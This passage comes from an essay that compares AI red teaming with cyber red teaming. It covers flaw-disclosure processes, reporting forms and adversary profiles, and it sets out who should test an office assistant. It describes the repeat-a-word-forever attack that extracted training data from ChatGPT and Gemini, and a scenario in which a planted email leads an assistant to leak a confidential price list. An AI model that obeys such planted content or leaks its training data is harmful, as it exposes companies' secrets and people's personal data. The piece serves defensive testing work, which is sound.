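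The strongest premise is that safe parts can combine into an unsafe whole. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents that leaked data even though CaMeL protected each agent. Testers who examined the agents one at a time would have missed the flaw. This is a good reason for people who understand the model and people who understand the software to test the assembled system together, though they could still come from two professions.

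*From Firewalls to Frontiers* also points out that cyber red teams have already adapted to the internet, cloud services and connected household devices. That record is encouraging, but it does not prove that they can adapt to AI. According to the paper, common software flaws tend to come from specific, isolated mistakes, while AI failures may appear only in rare situations and are often hard to explain.

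### What 168 papers on red teaming cover

The paper's main evidence that the two fields need each other is a review of 99 papers on AI red teaming and 69 on cyber red teaming. None of the AI papers reported agreeing terms before the test, scanning the system, analysing its vulnerabilities or exploiting ordinary software. The cyber papers covered the stages of a test better, but none described an attack on an AI component, while all 99 AI papers did.

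Part of this contrast was inevitable, because a paper about attacking a model is likely to count as AI red teaming. Researchers may also agree on a scope without reporting it in their papers. Some companies combine the two kinds of work, as Microsoft's red team did when it found an outdated video component in an AI application. The comparison is good evidence that two groups of researchers rarely use each other's methods, but weaker evidence about what professional teams do.

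### Therac-25 and automatic brakes

Spring and Bawa treat AI red teaming as part of AI testing, and AI testing as part of a framework called software testing, evaluation, verification and validation. Developers have used this framework for more than four decades to check that software is reliable and fit for its purpose.

CISA cites the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine whose software flaw led to several deaths, to show that safety is not a new concern. The example shows that software other than AI can also hurt people without an intruder, but it does not support giving AI red teaming to a security team. A cyber red team hired to break into the hospital's network would have had little reason to study the timing of the treatment software. Safety engineers were better placed to find that flaw, so CISA's argument and the Carnegie Mellon argument could lead a company to choose different testers.

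Their other example is automatic braking. The software interprets sensor data and helps when a driver may not react in time. It must handle unexpected pedestrians, slippery roads and drivers who follow too closely. Its designers consider how likely such events are and how large a safety margin the consequences justify, then test whether the real system matches their assumptions.

Braking engineers can define success more easily than the assistant's testers can, but the reasoning about safety margins applies to both.

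Spring and Bawa accept that AI requires some adaptations, but "none so large as to warrant a drastically different approach". They limit this claim to strategy and operations, and expect the tools and technical details to differ. People who call AI red teaming a separate discipline often have those technical details in mind, so the two positions differ less than they seem to. CISA is concerned that organisations will pay for two testing processes that do much the same job.

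### The argument for a separate process

Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, argue that the security profession's reporting system does not fit many AI failures. The programme behind the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities defines a vulnerability as an exploitable weakness that harms confidentiality, integrity or availability. An image generator that draws nearly every boss as a man does not meet that definition. Cattell and colleagues therefore use the word "flaw" for any unexpected behaviour outside a model's stated intent and scope.

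They also point out that people expect models to make mistakes. A spam filter will sometimes let through an unwanted message, and a report of one such message is of little use to the developer. A report that describes an easy way to get any message past the filter is valuable. Other failures are unacceptable even once. Somebody has to decide which reports describe real flaws, and the proposed process works as follows:

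1. The developer publishes a description of what the system is for and what its known limits are. The developer of a malware detector might state that it wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless files.
2. A user who finds behaviour that contradicts the description submits the inputs and outputs.
3. The developer checks whether the examples support the report and whether the behaviour violates the description. The developer may reject a report if the user picked an unrepresentative sample.
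4. The user can appeal to an independent panel, which may look at the developer's confidential data.
5. If the report succeeds, the examples become automatic tests that the developer reruns on later versions.

Much of this comes from security practice, including the appeals and the retests. The main change is that reports are judged against the description of one system instead of a general definition of vulnerability. A developer could exploit this by promising very little. Cattell and colleagues try to prevent that with a "common use" rule, which brings a use into scope once enough people adopt it, even if the developer never mentioned it. They don't specify how many people are enough.

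When Cattell and colleagues wrote their paper, they knew of only two entries in the vulnerability catalogue that concerned machine learning systems. The 2025 flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot later received an entry and severity scores, so the existing system can handle at least some attacks that work through a model. The argument for a separate process is now weaker for leaks caused by an attacker, but still strong for bias and harmful advice.

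Few dispute that AI red teaming needs outside expertise. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* acknowledges that cyber red teams mainly look for harm to organisations, such as lost money or reputation. It advises them to consult psychologists or sociologists about psychological harm, and chemists or virologists about weapons. It also recommends limiting testers' exposure to disturbing material and offering them support afterwards. The remaining disagreement is over whether a security team should call in these specialists or the specialists should have their own team and reporting system.

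### Separate reporting channels in practice

Some developers already separate reports about security from reports about content, which gives an idea of the drawbacks of a split. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations for *FLARE-AI*. OpenAI has one channel for vulnerabilities and another for harmful content. Google accepts reports of three of the four kinds of prompt attack defined in its reward programme, and sends reports about content elsewhere.

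Many of the researchers interviewed did not know these reporting channels existed or which one to use. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields, and only three of the 12 systems allowed anonymous reports. Someone who found a flaw in several companies' models had to fill in several forms, because developers rarely pass reports on to competitors.

The proposed solution, also called FLARE-AI, is a single form with six required fields. Its first three questions are whether harm has already occurred, whether someone could use the flaw maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Possessing such material can itself be a crime, so a penetration tester's habit of saving evidence would be dangerous here, and the form refers these cases to the appropriate authorities instead of accepting the report. For any other kind of flaw, the user can send one report to developers, security coordinators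 and incident databases at the same time.

The people behind FLARE-AI come from both sides of the dispute. They include Ghosh, who co-wrote the 2024 proposal for a separate process, and staff of CERT, a security coordination centre at the Carnegie Mellon institute whose researchers led *From Firewalls to Frontiers*. Their collaboration suggests that a shared reporting form is possible even if different specialists handle the reports afterwards. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether the form leads to more reports or faster repairs.

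### Rules of engagement and adversary profiles

AI red teams could adopt several habits from cyber red teams, whether or not AI red teaming counts as a separate discipline. The easiest is to write rules of engagement before the test. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* recommends that these cover the scope, the attackers to imitate, the evidence to deliver, legal protection for work in good faith, and a date after which the testers may publish. The testers should stay within the rules, and the company should keep them informed about repairs and disclosure.

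Legal protection matters especially because the company rents its model. According to the paper, leading providers' usage policies often did not protect researchers acting in good faith. A tester who tries to make the assistant produce forbidden content could therefore break the provider's terms even with the company's permission, which is another reason to get the provider's agreement first.

Cyber red teams also prepare profiles of the attackers they imitate, based on reports of real attacks and on records from the system itself. For the price list, a profile might read:

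- **Who:** a small criminal group that sells confidential documents to competitors.
- **Goal:** the current price list, worth about £1,000 to a buyer.
- **Access:** employees' email addresses, but no account at the company.
- **Knowledge:** which assistant the company uses, but not its system prompt.
- **Resources:** a commercial AI model to write emails, and a few days of work.

This profile rules out some tests. The group would not spend £10,000 on computing time for a better attack, and it could not type into the employee's chat window. The profile also helps testers judge whether an attack's result would be useful to the group. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* cites criticism of jailbreak research that counts a forbidden answer as a success without considering whether a web search would have found the same information. In the example, an email that makes the assistant reveal prices already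 published on the company's website would not help the thief.

The paper also criticizes AI red-teaming tools as mostly unmaintained research code, though that is no longer a fair description of PyRIT or garak.

### A flaw that one company patched and another shipped

In coordinated disclosure, the person who finds a flaw first reports it privately and gives the developer time to repair it. Nasr, Rando and colleagues (2025) followed this process for an attack on ChatGPT, described in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models*. They asked the model to repeat a word such as "poem" forever. It repeated the word several hundred times, then produced unrelated text, some of it copied from its training data. They extracted 27,171 distinct passages of training data with $200 worth of queries. Some of the model's output contained phone numbers or email addresses.

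Nasr and colleagues discovered the flaw on 11 July 2023, reported it to OpenAI on 30 August and waited 90 days before publishing, a standard period in software security. OpenAI blocked the attack. Google then released its Gemini models, and the researchers found that these could also leak training data. Gemini 1.5 Pro departed from the repetition task in 44 per cent of 3,750 responses. Only 0.35 per cent of the tokens in those responses came from known training text, and the passages came from 23 documents.

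*From Firewalls to Frontiers* suggests that better coordination could have prevented the second case, but Google already had information about the attack. Six of the ten people who wrote the study worked at Google DeepMind, and the attack was public before Gemini came out. The second case more likely happened because nobody had a general remedy. Nasr and colleagues say that OpenAI's patch stopped their particular attack but did not fix the underlying problem. Google may also have reduced the problem, since Gemini leaked far less, though the study cannot show why.

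The case shows that the security profession's disclosure process can work for an AI flaw, at least to warn a developer and allow time for a response. But a warning may not be enough. With ordinary software, a second company that uses the same faulty component can install the same update. OpenAI's patch could not repair Gemini, so Google needed its own defence and a test to check it. A useful AI disclosure would therefore include prompts that other developers can run on their models before release, much like the automatic tests that Cattell and colleagues propose.

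### Legal duties and voluntary guides

Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to conduct and document adversarial testing. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The duty has applied since 2 August 2025, but it does not fall on a company that builds an office assistant with another provider's model. Article 73, on reporting serious incidents, concerns high-risk systems such as those that screen job applicants. An assistant that only answers suppliers' emails would probably not count as one.

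US work on agents is at an earlier stage and relies on voluntary standards. NIST announced its *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) in February, promising guidelines for industry, research into how agents prove their identity, and security evaluations. When the initiative launched, NIST was still asking for comments on agent security and on a paper about identity and authorisation. The initiative does not require anyone to test an agent.

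The guides from OWASP, a foundation that publishes free advice on software security, are voluntary as well. Its *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) covers the model, the application around it, the infrastructure and the system's behaviour while running. Its *AI Testing Guide* (2025) covers a similar range and also includes the data. Both treat model attacks and software flaws as parts of the same job, which matches the Carnegie Mellon position. Longpre and colleagues also base their categories of flaws on OWASP's lists of common AI risks.

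None of these documents sets a testing schedule for the office assistant. PCI DSS would set one for the web server if it handled payment card data, but the company has to set its own requirements for testing the assistant's behaviour.

### Who should test what

The company can assign the work by question and leave the names of the teams until later:

| Question about the office assistant | Suitable test |
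|---|---|
| Should an assistant that reads strangers' email be able to send files at all? | Design review, before the company buys or builds anything |
| Can a visitor to the help page read saved conversations? | Penetration test |
| Does the software block a confidential file whatever the model generates? | Penetration test |
| How often does the email filter miss malicious messages that an attacker has altered within set limits? | Adversarial machine learning testing |
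| Can a stranger's email make the assistant send out the price list, and how often? | AI red teaming of the assembled system |
| Could its advice harm an employee who mentions self-harm? | AI red teaming with a psychologist |
| Has a new model version made an old attack work again? | Continuous red teaming with the regression set |
| Would security staff notice a criminal group stealing the price list by any route? | Cyber red team, with AI expertise |
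| Does the assistant usually give suppliers the right delivery date? | Ordinary quality testing |

Some findings will need more than one kind of tester. If the planted email works, an AI red teamer can measure how often it does, while a penetration tester looks for a way to block the route by which data leaks. The two teams need a shared list of findings and one manager who decides which repairs come first. Otherwise, each team may assume the other is dealing with the leak.

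The order of the tests matters too. According to *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, cyber red teams use automated tools to clear away the easy flaws first, because real attackers start with those. The company could scan the web server, run the penetration test and make the repairs before it pays people to write hundreds of deceptive emails. Until the company repairs the help page, a thief can read employees' conversations about supplier prices there without deceiving the assistant.
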